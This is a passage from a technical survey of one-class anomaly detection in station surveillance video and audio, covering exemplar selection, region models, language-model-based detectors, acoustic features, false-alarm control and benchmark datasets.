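Storing every patch from several weeks of video would take too much space, so these systems keep a selection. *Street Scene* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used dataset of city-street footage, describes a selection method that later work has followed closely, although the paper itself used hand-made features. The software starts with an empty set and adds the first normal example. It then compares each new example with the nearest stored one and adds it only if the distance between them exceeds a limit. Footage of ten thousand similar commuters might produce only a few dozen stored examples. If the station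 later opens a shop, the operator can add examples of people queuing outside it without retraining anything.

This kind of selection makes contamination worse because the software discards examples that resemble others and keeps the ones that do not. An assault that happened once during the training weeks is therefore almost certain to enter the set.

The borrowed network also limits what the distance can measure, because it was trained on other pictures for another purpose. *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (Yang and Radke, 2025) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, to summarise each object in 512 numbers. Replacing these with four numbers, which recorded only whether the object was a person, a bicycle, a car or a motorcycle, worked slightly better on the street footage.

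### Objects and bodies

That result helps explain the appeal of object-level methods. These first run an object detector, a network trained to draw boxes around things such as people and suitcases. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. Each person on the concourse becomes a short record of class, size, position, speed and direction, and the normality model describes those records. The records leave out the background and much of the effect of lighting. A result such as "person, moving at 4 m/s towards the exit" is also easier for an operator to interpret than a patch of high error.

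However, the normality model can score only what the detector finds. Yang and Radke's detector missed many objects in footage taken from above, where the light changed and people blocked one another from view. They therefore added any region that stood out against a learned picture of the background, then used another check to remove regions that contained no object. Their system also has to assign every object to one of four classes. It would label a fallen ceiling panel on the concourse as whichever class it most resembled, and could flag the panel only if that class or the panel's movement was unusual in that spot.

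Another limit is that the system follows each object for only three frames on the street dataset. Yang and Radke acknowledge that it is weak on behaviour that unfolds over a long path, such as soliciting. Loitering would pose the same problem. *Learning what is normal* (2026), a doctoral thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposes a one-class method that works on whole trajectories of any length, so the duration of a visit can itself be anomalous.

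Some events are unusual only because of a relationship between objects. For example, two people standing close together are normal, and one grabbing the other's collar may not change either person's speed or direction. Mumcu and colleagues therefore pair nearby objects and score each pair. They have no measurement of depth, so they estimate it from how high an object appears in the image, assuming that everything stands on the ground and that higher means farther away, which would be wrong for a person on a staircase.

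Body-pose methods reduce a person still further, to the positions of joints such as the shoulders, elbows and knees. The normality model, which might be a normalizing flow, takes a short sequence of these skeletons as input. Falling, kicking and climbing stand out because they put joints in unusual arrangements. The skeletons leave out clothing, skin colour and the background, which is one reason pose also interests people concerned with privacy.

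Reducing people to skeletons also removes the objects around them. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) gives the example of a person carrying a weapon, which is harder to detect without the pixels. The survey adds that such methods depend on accurate preprocessing. If a pillar hides someone's legs, the pose software may guess where they are, and the detector will score the guess. Designers also often shift and rescale skeletons so that near and distant people look alike, which removes each person's position in the scene.

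### The same act in two places

In a station, whether behaviour is normal depends heavily on where it happens. Suppose the concourse camera also covers the end of a platform and a few metres of track. A passenger walking at 1.4 metres per second is normal on the platform and anomalous on the track, though his appearance, speed and skeleton are the same in both places. Ramachandra and colleagues call this a location-dependent anomaly. Their example is a scene with two patches of grass, where people often walk on one and never on the other. A model that has learned only that people sometimes walk on grass can't tell the normal case from the anomalous one.

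Frame-reconstruction networks are especially poor at detecting familiar objects in unusual places. Most are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole image. This lets a network process a suitcase the same way wherever it appears, but it keeps little information about the suitcase's location. Yang and Radke demonstrated the problem with a toy dataset in which red squares appeared only in the upper left of the image and blue circles only in the lower half. They trained an autoencoder on these images, then gave it new ones with the shapes in any position. It copied the misplaced shapes perfectly, so their anomaly scores were no higher than those of correctly placed shapes.

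The remedy is to divide the image into regions and give each its own normality model. A small example with only one feature, the class of the object, shows the effect. The score is −ln p, where p is the share of objects of that class in the training recordings:

| Normality model | Share of objects that were people | Score of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95% | 0.05 |
| Platform region | 98% | 0.02 |
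| Track region | 0.1% (staff on the line) | 6.9 |

The whole-image model gives the person on the track a score of 0.05, the same as everyone else. The track region's own model gives him 6.9. If people at this station often crossed the line, as in the previous section, and made up 5 per cent of the objects in the track region, that score would drop to 3.0.

The simplest regions are rectangles. *Street Scene* divides the frame into a grid of rectangles and compares a new patch only with examples stored for the same rectangle. But a fine grid leaves little training data in each region. Yang and Radke found that with squares of 40 by 40 pixels, many squares contained no training examples. Squares of 80 by 80 still needed 144 separate models, many describing the same stretch of road.

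Yang and Radke instead find the regions automatically. During training, their software records the class, main direction and speed band of every tracked object on a map of the image. Each object counts most at its own position and less at the pixels around it, and with enough footage every pixel has a record of what has passed over it. A Gaussian mixture then groups pixels with similar records. On the street dataset, this produced 12 regions that matched traffic lanes, cycle lanes and pavements, without any labels. A second Gaussian mixture for each region describes its normal objects with six numbers, four for class and two for movement. The score of a new object is its negative log-likelihood under the mixture for the region where its track begins, and the score of a frame is the highest score among its objects.

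They chose the number of regions by checking how unlikely each region's normal activity was under the other regions' models, since good regions should differ. By that measure, 12 regions did better than 6, 8, 10 or 16. In one test video, a man got out of a parked car, stood in the cycle lane and then walked across the road. His score stayed low while he moved normally around the parked cars and the cycle lane, and jumped when he reached the traffic lanes.

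The comparison with the grid was closer than this example suggests. The 12 regions were better at marking the right part of the image, but the 144 squares had a slightly higher frame-level AUC (0.70 against 0.67). Squares might work just as well if a station only needs to know when something is odd. Regions would be better for showing operators where to look, and staff could also check the map of what the system treats as normal in each part of the hall.

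Background appearance is a poor substitute for this kind of map, because opposing traffic lanes have the same surface and entry and exit gates may look identical. Yang and Radke got clearly worse results when they tried regions drawn by a standard network that labels road, pavement and so on, which they attribute to the missing information about movement.

Region models assign each object to exactly one region, so a small error in the boundary between platform and track can completely change a person's score. The map is also tied to pixel positions. If someone knocks the camera, the platform's normality model may cover part of the track. Every camera needs its own map, and Yang and Radke had to build and train 13 for a university campus dataset with 13 scenes.

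What is normal also depends on the time of day. Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of people entering a cinema at dawn, and suggest using different models for different times of day. But each extra division leaves less data for each model. Modelling twelve regions separately for each hour of the day would take 288 models, some covering regions that few people enter at that hour.

### Rules and descriptions learned from the scene

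In 2024, researchers began using large language models and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models already contain much general knowledge about burglary, fire and fighting. Some methods use them only to describe the scene, and still learn what is normal from footage of that scene.

*Follow the Rules* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents AnomalyRuler, a one-class detector whose model of normality is a list of rules. Yang and colleagues first tried a method without such rules, using a vision-language model to describe frames of campus footage and asking a language model whether each description was normal or anomalous. This method caught only 6.2 per cent of the anomalous frames. Its few alerts were nearly always right, but it accepted almost everything as normal, including activities that the dataset treats as anomalies, such as skateboarding, which is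 generally considered normal but may be forbidden at a restricted site.

AnomalyRuler takes ten random frames of normal footage and has a vision-language model describe the people and surroundings in each. From each description, a language model writes rules for what is normal and opposite rules for what is anomalous. If people in the frame are walking, the anomaly rule might cover any other way of moving, such as cycling or skateboarding. The language model then compares the ten sets and keeps the rules that recur, in case one description was wrong. During detection, the system describes each new frame, looks for words from the anomaly rules, smooths the results over time and has a second language model check them against the rules. The anomaly score is a weighted average over time of the second model's yes-or-no answers.

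With these rules, the system detected 64 per cent of anomalous frames, and about 90 per cent of the frames it flagged were anomalous. Its frame-level AUC was 0.852. The best of the 15 trained one-class detectors in the comparison, a pose-based method, scored 0.859.

The normality model is very small, however. Something that happens in only one of the ten frames will probably be voted out, so whether the concourse's after-midnight cleaners count as normal would depend on which frames were sampled. More footage did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of frames from 20 to 200, the AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.722, because the extra descriptions made an already long text more repetitive. The anomaly rules also come only partly from the footage, which shows that people walk, while the language model supplies the list of things that count as not walking. Because the system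 describes whole frames, it can't locate an anomaly within the image.

Mumcu and colleagues' 2025 system, MLLM-EVAD, skips the rules and compares descriptions directly. It detects and tracks objects, cuts out each one or each close pair, and gives a multimodal language model (one that handles images and text) two crops taken about a second apart. The model writes a sentence on what the object or pair is doing. A smaller network turns the sentence into an embedding, and the system keeps a varied set of normal embeddings, using the same selection method as *Street Scene*. The score is

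s(r) = 1 − maxₑ cos(I_r, e)

where I_r is the embedding of the new sentence r, e runs over the stored normal embeddings, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

For one detected anomaly, the sentence was "The person is crouching down on the ground", and the closest normal one was "The person is walking across the grass". An operator can read both and judge whether the difference matters. Five people rated such explanations for ten clips at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for explanations written by a person. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

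The descriptions have to be consistent, but they don't have to be accurate. If the language model always calls a certain type of suitcase a dog, it will do so in training too, and the suitcase will still count as normal. The descriptions also have to be detailed enough. Replacing one language model with another that wrote fuller sentences improved the results.

A sentence describing the footage can also leave out movement and location. On two datasets where many anomalies depend on speed or direction, Mumcu and colleagues found the descriptions insufficient alone and combined them with a method that tracks position and movement. Location affects the score only if the sentence mentions it. "A person is walking on the railway track" would score highly, but a passenger behind a staff-only rope may be described only as "walking across the hall". The language model is also slow, which Mumcu and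 colleagues list as an obstacle to live use.

### Importing an idea of the abnormal

Training-free detectors go further and take their idea of normality from a pretrained model. *Cog-VADU* (2026) argues for this approach, describing anomaly detection as reasoning about context as well as spotting deviations from a pattern. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 46 papers on video anomaly detection at major conferences in 2024 and 2025 relied on a language model's built-in notion of normality.

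Yin, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, begin with a list of crimes and a short label for the type of footage, such as "surveillance footage". For each crime, a language model writes 20 descriptions of what it looks like and 20 descriptions of calm, ordinary scenes. The software then embeds the descriptions and each video frame with a pretrained network that places images and text in the same space. For each crime, it averages the frame's similarity to the best-matching half of the crime descriptions, u⁺, and to the best-matching half of the calm ones, u⁻. The score is

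s = sigmoid((0.9u⁺ − u⁻) / 0.03)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The frame takes its highest score across all the crimes. Suppose a frame of commuters running for a train has a similarity of 0.25 to the robbery descriptions and 0.20 to the calm ones. Its score is 0.70. If the calm descriptions matched equally well, the score would be 0.30.

The wording of the calm descriptions therefore affects the result a great deal. In Yin and colleagues' tests on crime footage, the frame-level AUC was 0.725 with crime descriptions alone, 0.856 with ordinary descriptions of normal scenes added, and 0.888 when they told the language model to avoid ambiguous actions. Running is one of their examples, since people also run from violence. Avoiding such actions helps separate crimes from quiet scenes, but in a station it leaves running out of the calm descriptions,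 even though passengers run every day.

NOVA does take one additional example of normality from each video. It averages the embeddings of 32 frames from the first 512, about 20 seconds at 25 frames a second, giving less weight to frames that already look suspicious. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this average stays fixed for the rest of the video, although what is normal may change. On a concourse, for example, an average taken at five in the morning would still be used as an example of normality during rush hour.

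NOVA reduces the anomaly scores of still frames, because these often cause false alarms. With its published settings, a frame in which nothing changes keeps only 40 per cent of its score. This would lower the score of an empty corridor, but also of one in which somebody lies unconscious.

*SphereVAD* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures instead of descriptions. Huang and colleagues generated about 2,000 synthetic images, half labelled normal and half abnormal, and passed them through a multimodal language model. They used the numbers from one of its internal layers, called embeddings, rather than its written answers. The embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, within a cone of about 13 degrees, so the method first removes the shared direction to spread them out. It then groups the synthetic images to find typical normal and abnormal directions. A camera clip gets a high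 score if its direction is closer to an abnormal one than to any normal one.

The full version of the method also uses the videos under test, both to find the shared direction and to smooth the scores of similar clips. The live version uses only the synthetic images, so its definition of normal does not draw on footage from the camera it monitors. It processes 59 frames a second on one high-end graphics processor. *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025) similarly relies on general concepts, replacing broad labels such as "robbery" with visible cues, such as one person confronting another or somebody taking property.

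An idea of abnormality that doesn't come from a station's own footage may be enough if the station mainly wants to detect fires and fights. Detectors that start from a list of crimes are closer to known-event detectors than to one-class detectors, though they use written descriptions instead of recorded examples. They are likely to miss events that are unusual only at the station, such as a passenger waiting behind the ticket office, and to flag local habits that resemble trouble. Yang and Radke attribute much of the success of language models on benchmarks to the overlap between common-sense ideas of abnormality and the anomalies in the datasets. They also warn that this common sense may carry harmful bias.

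In *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, a 2025 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues investigated where such errors come from. They studied which objects and phrases often appear together in the data used to train vision-language models, then tested the models on video under different conditions. If an object usually appeared with words for violence or for ordinary life, the models tended to apply the same association to the video, and they made mistakes when the object appeared in a setting where it did not fit. On the concourse, a knife at the sandwich counter might raise the score, while a thief in a cleaner's uniform might lower it.

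Zhang and colleagues addressed this with further training on pairs of clips that look alike but differ in meaning. This improved results on six benchmarks, particularly where the answer depended on the scene. But the extra training teaches a model to pay more attention to settings in general, so someone would still have to supply information about what is normal at this particular counter.

Station staff could define in writing what counts as abnormal. *AnyAnomaly* (2025) describes a training-free detector that accepts such definitions, so staff could enter "person on the track" without collecting any footage. But Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, found that models can score well on benchmarks while almost ignoring the definition, since separating the target events from normal footage is often enough. Staff could test a detector by changing the definition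 and running the same video again to see whether different parts now score highly.

The last method in *Learning what is normal* starts from a scene's normal footage and uses video-generation and multimodal language models to create plausible anomalies in it. A one-class detector helps filter the generated anomalies, which then train a smaller, faster detector. Because the anomalies come from the generator's general knowledge, the finished detector may inherit the generator's assumptions about what an anomaly looks like.

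## How recorded sound becomes an anomaly score

Microphones in this research commonly measure air pressure 16,000 times a second, which produces about one four-thousandth as much data as the concourse camera. The raw measurements are still hard to compare directly, because two recordings of the same door slam that start a thousandth of a second apart differ at almost every point. The software therefore first works out which pitches are present and how strong they are.

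### From air pressure to features

The system first cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows. In *A Novel Approach for Automatic Acoustic Novelty Detection Using a Denoising Autoencoder*, Marchi, Vesperini and colleagues used 30-millisecond windows that started every 10 milliseconds. Koizumi and colleagues used 32-millisecond windows that started every 16. Most systems use windows of about 25 to 64 milliseconds. A window can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least roughly one divided by its length in seconds, which is 33 hertz for 30 milliseconds. A longer window can separate closer frequencies, but it gives a less precise time for a sudden sound such as breaking glass.

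A Fourier transform then uses the window's 512 measurements to calculate the power at 257 frequencies, spaced 31.25 hertz apart from 0 to 8,000 hertz. The results from successive windows, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, an image with time along the horizontal axis and frequency along the vertical. On the concourse, the ventilation would appear as a steady band near the bottom and an announcement as a stack of wavy lines. A dropped tray would appear as a bright vertical stripe, because a sharp impact contains many frequencies at once.

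Most systems compress the spectrogram by adding up the power in a few dozen bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The usual spacing follows the mel scale:

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz. The range from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers 521 units on this scale and the range from 7,000 to 8,000 covers only 138, so the lower range gets nearly four times as many bands. The software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, which matches the way people judge loudness. Many systems then reduce the bands to about a dozen mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Speech recognisers use the same coefficients, so this compression does not reliably remove what people say.

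One window is too short to show how a sound develops. Marchi and colleagues therefore added the increase in each of their 26 bands since the previous window. With a measure of overall energy, this gave 54 numbers per window. Koizumi and colleagues joined 11 consecutive windows of 40 bands into one input of 440 numbers, covering about a fifth of a second.

Any of the normality models already described can take these numbers as input. With a Gaussian mixture, the score is −ln p(x) as before. Sound researchers also use hidden Markov models, which take the order of the windows into account. Such a model represents a sound as a series of unobserved states, each with its own mixture, and learns how likely each state is to follow another. For example, a train arrival might consist of a rumble, then brakes, then the door chime. Brakes without the rumble before them would get a higher anomaly score,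 even if every window sounded normal on its own.

### Experiments in homes, corridors and stations

In *Probabilistic novelty detection for acoustic surveillance under real-world conditions*, Ntalampiras, Potamitis and Fakotakis (2011) recorded normal and abnormal events in a smart home, an open public space and an office corridor, and trained one-class detectors on the normal ones. They compared a Gaussian mixture, a hidden Markov model and a method that fits a separate mixture to each recording and keeps the one closest to all the others as the model of normality. According to Crocco and colleagues, this last method did better in complex places with many different normal sounds. Ntalampiras, Potamitis and Fakotakis had earlier found, in *Identification of abnormal audio events based on probabilistic novelty detection* (2010), that novelty detection outperformed classification on recordings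 from similar settings.

The 2011 detectors flagged any event less likely than the least likely event in the training data. This rule needs no abnormal examples and never raises an alert on the training recordings. It is fragile, because a single scream during the training weeks would lower the threshold to the likelihood of that scream. Longer recordings can only lower the threshold further.

Lecomte and colleagues (2011) instead fitted a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel to the background sound. *One Class Support Vector Machines for audio abnormal events detection* describes a set of decision functions built on the trained model, which let an operator trade false alarms against misses without retraining. The method also combines the output over time, so that one odd window counts for less. Crocco and colleagues note that the method suits continuous relearning less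 well than a Gaussian mixture because it needs more computation.

A single boundary around every normal sound in a station is also rather loose. *Method and System for Detecting Sound Events in a Given Environment* (Lecomte, Capman and colleagues, 2014), a later patent application for the French defence company Thales, describes splitting the background into groups and training a one-class support vector machine for each. The software uses these classifiers to reassign recordings to groups, retrains the classifiers, and repeats both steps until few recordings change group. For a metro platform, the application lists trains, ventilation, conversation, door warnings and announcements as normal. Its examples of abnormal sounds include gunshots, fights and breaking glass, but also animals and "children kicking up a rumpus".

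Marchi and colleagues brought autoencoders to the problem in 2015, using recordings of a family's living room, not a public space. They trained on 100 minutes of talk, television, play and meals. Into another 70 minutes they digitally mixed 267 alarms, screams, falls and sounds of things breaking. Their network was a denoising autoencoder, which receives its input with random noise added and has to rebuild the clean version, so it can't succeed by simply copying. They calculated the threshold afresh for every 30 seconds of sound:

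threshold = β × median(e₁, …, e_N)

Here e₁ to e_N are the reconstruction errors of the windows in those 30 seconds, and β is a constant between 1 and 2. In a noisy hour the errors rise together, and so does the threshold. But a siren that lasted more than 15 seconds would make up most of the windows and raise the threshold used to detect it.

The best network reached a precision of 94.7 per cent and detected 92.0 per cent of the added sounds. Researchers often combine these two measures as the F1 score, or F-measure, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The network scored 93.4 per cent, compared with 91.4 for a hidden Markov model and 89.4 for a Gaussian mixture, which is a small lead over the older methods. Its score ranged from 92.3 to 93.4 depending on its size and the amount of added noise, and the researchers reported the best settings. The best version reads each recording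 both forwards and backwards, so it can't run live.

The test also favored the network, because abnormal sounds filled almost a fifth of the recording. If the percentages refer to events, the network raised about 14 false alarms in 70 minutes. At that rate, it would raise about 280 a day from one microphone, while a real scream might occur once a month.

In 2018, Hayashi, Komatsu and colleagues, in *Anomalous Sound Event Detection Based on WaveNet*, tested detectors on two weeks of sound from a subway station. They trained on the first week, cut the second into 30-second pieces, and added screams, growls and breaking glass from a sound-effects library to each piece. Their detector skips the comparison of spectrograms and predicts the waveform itself, one measurement at a time. For each measurement it gives a probability to each of 256 possible levels. The anomaly score is the entropy of those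 probabilities, which measures how spread out they are:

e = −Σ_c y_c log₂ y_c

Here y_c is the probability of level c. The entropy is 0 when the network gives one level all the probability and 8 when it gives all 256 levels equal probability. Predictions are flatter for unfamiliar sounds than for familiar ones, which raises the entropy. The software then smooths the result, fills short gaps and discards events that are too brief.

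This detector reached an F1 score of 75.0 per cent for finding the start of each event, against 65.8 for an ordinary autoencoder and 69.2 for the best of the other networks. In one example, it detected breaking glass among the clicks of high heels, although the two sounds are hard to tell apart on the spectrogram. The background is much more like the concourse than Marchi's living room was, and the scores are correspondingly lower. But the anomalies still came from a sound library, and every half-minute contained at least one.

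The fullest attempt to put such a system into working stations was VANAHEIM, a European project that ran from 2010 to 2013 in the metros of Turin and Paris, with a budget of about €5.5 million. *Unsupervised Activity Analysis and Monitoring Algorithms for Effective Surveillance Systems* (Odobez, Carincotte et al., 2012) describes its audio module, which modelled normal station sound with Gaussian mixtures or one-class support vector machines. The researchers demonstrated the module by mixing abnormal sounds into real station recordings.

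The module ranked microphones by how abnormal they sounded and did not need to raise alarms. Carincotte, Forchino and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating innovative audio/video analysis in real-world surveillance platforms*, explain that an operator can look at several pictures at once but can't follow several soundtracks played together, so choosing the right one matters more for sound than for video. The module could show each microphone's abnormality as a gauge on the video wall or bring up the nearby camera. Selecting a harmless oddity does little harm, since the screen would have shown some ordinary scene anyway. The project team asked staff in both cities how usable the whole system was, but published no detection or false-alarm rate for the audio module.

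### Detectors for particular sounds

Many products and papers labelled "audio surveillance" use known-event detectors, trained on labelled recordings of screams, gunshots or breaking glass. Crocco and colleagues describe one design that runs a scream classifier and a gunshot classifier in parallel and raises an alert if either detects its target sound.

*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, by Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues, describes a phone app that classifies sound in two-second pieces. A classifier trained on screams, crying and ordinary speech wrongly accepted about 10 per cent of other sounds. Adding a second classifier trained on labelled background sounds from homes, streets, machines, television and crowds reduced this to about 1 per cent, with hardly any loss of true screams. However, the method is only as general as its examples, and 315 of the 340 distress clips came from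 women. Laffitte, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise abnormal sounds in public transport and found this difficult in loud surroundings.

Some one-class systems classify known sounds instead of detecting novel ones. *Using One-Class SVMs and Wavelets for Audio Surveillance* (Rabaoui et al., 2008) sorts 1,015 sounds into nine known classes. It trains a separate one-class SVM for each class and assigns each new sound to the class it resembles most. None of the SVMs models the normal sound of a place. The design can reject a sound that fits none of the nine classes, but on a concourse that sound might be something ordinary, such as a suitcase.

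Some projects combined the approaches. Researchers on ADABTS, another European project, modelled both specific threats, such as violence, and typical behaviour in a given setting, and used video and sound to look for both, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Anyone reporting accuracy for such a system needs to specify which part raised the alert.

### Distance, echo and dropped trays

A microphone records the sum of all the sounds that reach it, whereas a camera records only the nearer person when one stands in front of another. A scream may therefore be mixed with the noise of a train, an announcement and many conversations. How much the scream changes the features depends on how loud it is relative to the other sounds.

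Hayashi and colleagues added their sounds at 20, 10 and 0 decibels above the background. At 20 decibels the added sound has a hundred times the background's power, and at 0 decibels they have equal power. In open air, sound loses 20 decibels when the distance grows tenfold, so this range corresponds to the same scream heard from 2 metres and from 20 metres. The table shows how much the added sound raises a frequency band's log energy. The last column assumes that the band's normal log energy has a standard deviation of 0.5.

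| Distance to microphone | Scream relative to background | Rise in log energy | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | +20 dB | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 20 m | 0 dB | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 63 m | −10 dB | 0.10 | 0.2 |

At 20 metres the scream is within ordinary variation for that band, so a detector has to combine bands and windows to find it. In a large hall, many real incidents would happen that far from the nearest microphone.

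Echoes from walls reach the microphone after the direct sound and stretch it out, which matters less for a bang than for a more detailed sound such as a scream. *Experiments of Acoustic Event Detection and Localization in an Underground Station* reports early tests of a prototype using microphone arrays. The prototype had worked very well in a demonstration room, but in the station it detected explosions satisfactorily and did less well on screams.

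Background noise also changes from hour to hour. The simplest remedy is to set different thresholds for day and night. A more flexible one is to keep updating the normality model, but then any sound that grows slowly or lasts long enough becomes part of the background and goes undetected. Crocco and colleagues give the example of an aircraft passing overhead, and an alarm bell that nobody switches off would be missed for the same reason.

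A detector that measures only loudness will flag loud but harmless events, such as a tray dropped at the coffee stand. Arslan (2019), in *A New Approach to Real Time Impulsive Sound Detection for Surveillance Applications*, adds that such detectors' fixed windows can cut one event in two, and that no single window length suits every kind of bang. A normality model that uses pitch as well as loudness can learn to treat the sound of a dropped tray as normal if the training recordings contain enough examples. If there are only a few, a single mixture may give them almost no weight.

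One method that Crocco and colleagues describe deals with rare background sounds in stages. A first Gaussian mixture learns from all the recordings, a second learns from the sounds that fitted the first badly, and so on. The detector flags a new sound only if every stage rejects it. This would stop the alerts about trays, but if the training weeks included a fight, a later stage could learn to accept the sound of fighting too.

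### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

A control room can deal with only so many alerts. Koizumi and colleagues therefore choose the false-alarm rate first and train the network to detect as much as possible at that rate. The idea comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics. Suppose that the densities of normal sounds, p⁺, and of anomalous sounds, p⁻, are both known. Of all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that detects the most anomalies flags a sound x when

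p⁻(x) / p⁺(x) > k

for some constant k. A one-class detector has no p⁻. If anomalies are spread evenly, as Tax assumed, p⁻ is constant and the rule becomes the familiar one of flagging sounds with a low normal density. Koizumi and colleagues instead filled the gap with the simulated anomalies described earlier, and trained their autoencoder to

maximise TPR(Θ, t_ρ) − FPR(Θ, t_ρ)

Here Θ is the network's weights, TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false-alarm rate, and t_ρ is the threshold at which the false-alarm rate equals the chosen value ρ.

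Each training step takes 512 normal inputs and 512 simulated anomalies. The software sorts the anomaly scores s(x) of the normal inputs from highest to lowest and, with ρ at 0.2, uses the 102nd as the threshold t_ρ. It then estimates what share of each group scores above the threshold. An exact count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for adjusting the network's weights. The software therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether each score exceeds the threshold with sigmoid(s(x) − t_ρ).

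The main test used an air conditioner as the normal sound. The anomalies were 140 office sounds, such as slamming doors and ringing phones, 15 to 25 decibels quieter than the machine. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the system detected more anomalies with the new training than with ordinary training in every condition. Another version was trained to maximise the AUC, which counts performance at every threshold, including those no control room would use. It did worse at low false-alarm rates and better at moderate and high ones.

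Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alerts when the windows are short. In trials on a 3D printer and two pumps, Koizumi and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.1 per cent of the training windows exceeded it, and treated a single window above it as an anomaly. At one window every 16 milliseconds, that rate would mean 225 false alarms an hour. To get one a day without smoothing, the station would need a threshold that only one normal window in 5.4 million exceeded. Estimating that threshold reliably would take at least several days of recordings. Staff would need only ordinary station sound to set such a threshold for any detector.

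### Machines instead of people

Koizumi's choice of machines is typical of recent work. Nunes (2021), in *Anomalous Sound Detection with Machine Learning*, reviewed 31 studies published since 2010. Two of the three datasets these studies used most contain machine sounds. The third contains screams, gunshots and breaking glass, so it is a dataset for detecting known events. Seven of the studies came from the 2020 workshop of DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a yearly research challenge. In one of its tasks, entrants train their systems only on normal machine sounds and are tested on faults.

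Shin and Lee (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, report experiments on nine types of machine from the data behind the 2020 and 2022 challenges. The results are not official challenge rankings. They trained several kinds of network with a similar design and scored sounds by Mahalanobis distance from the normal ones. The best AUC was 0.67, where chance is 0.5. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.75 using features from a network of the same family, though not necessarily the same size. Detecting a fault from normal sound alone therefore remains hard even when the microphone records one known machine.

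Shin and Lee also checked whether networks that did better on their training task were better at detecting faults. None of the 21 relationships they tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The network that rebuilt normal sound most accurately was not consistently the best detector. Engineers at a station would be tempted to choose a detector by how accurately it rebuilds normal sound, because they have plenty of normal sound and almost no labelled incidents.

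An AUC of 0.67 on machine sounds can't be used to estimate the AUC for streets or stations. A scream close to a microphone stands out far more than a worn bearing, but the normal sound of a concourse varies far more than that of a pump. Newer versions of the machine benchmarks include background noise and changed recording conditions, but not crowds, football chants or seasonal buskers.

For public places, the station recordings of Hayashi and colleagues come closest to a realistic test, with one week of training, one week of testing and incidents taken from a sound library. They can't show how many real assaults a detector would catch at real distances, how many alerts each microphone would send on a normal day, or how long a model would stay accurate as the station changes. To find out, researchers would need months of sound from the same microphones and a log of the incidents that staff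 dealt with.

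## What benchmark scores measure and what they miss

Several public video datasets have labels marking the anomalous frames, so researchers can test different detectors on the same footage. They usually report frame-level AUC, which depends on the footage and the rules for counting a correct detection as well as on the detector. A high score on footage of a campus walkway is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a railway concourse.

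### The footage

The two UCSD Pedestrian datasets, Ped1 and Ped2, each come from a single camera above a walkway. People walking along it are normal. According to Ramachandra and colleagues, the anomalies are mostly things other than pedestrians, such as bicycles, skateboards, carts and wheelchairs, along with people who cut across the walkway. The clips last 200 frames at most, and a detector can find every anomaly by examining each frame separately. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of Ped2 test frames contain an anomaly.

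CUHK Avenue shows people walking past, into and out of a university building. Most of its 47 anomalous events are staged. The events include people throwing papers or a bag into the air, a child skipping, somebody walking the wrong way, and a bag lying on the grass.

ShanghaiTech covers 13 places on a campus, and researchers normally train one model on all of them. Its 130 anomalous events include cycling, skateboarding, running and fighting. That averages ten events per place, too few to treat each place as a separate test.

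Street Scene was filmed in daylight over two summers by one camera above a two-lane street with cycle lanes and pavements. Its 205 anomalous events occurred naturally. To define normality, the designers kept only training clips in which pedestrians walk along the pavement in one direction, cars stay in their lanes or park legally, and cyclists ride the right way in the cycle lanes. The most common anomalies are jaywalking (61 cases), cyclists outside their lane (42) and loitering (36). Dogs on the pavement (11) and a traffic warden writing a ticket also count as anomalies, but only because the training clips contain nothing like them.

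UCF-Crime holds 128 hours of internet video from hundreds of cameras, with crimes and accidents as the anomalies, and was designed for weakly supervised detectors. One-class detectors can train on its normal videos, but they do poorly because what counts as normal differs between the places filmed. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the best one-class method in its comparison scored more than 12 AUC points below a training-free detector.

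On the other datasets, recent one-class scores fall as the scenes become busier. The frame-prediction detector in *MS2CAST* (Safaei and Kazemi, 2026) reached 0.965 on Ped2. In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee (2026) measured 0.903 for one detector on Avenue and 0.893 for another on ShanghaiTech. Yang and Radke obtained the best Street Scene result, 0.70, with a grid of 144 separate models.

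| Dataset | Cameras or places | Test frames | Anomalous events | Recent high one-class AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 1 | 2,010 | 23 | 0.965 |
| CUHK Avenue | 1 | 15,324 | 47 | 0.903 |
| ShanghaiTech | 13 | 42,883 | 130 | 0.893 |
| Street Scene | 1 | 146,410 | 205 | 0.70 |

Sources can disagree even on the number of events in a dataset. *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 12 events in Ped2, rather than 23.

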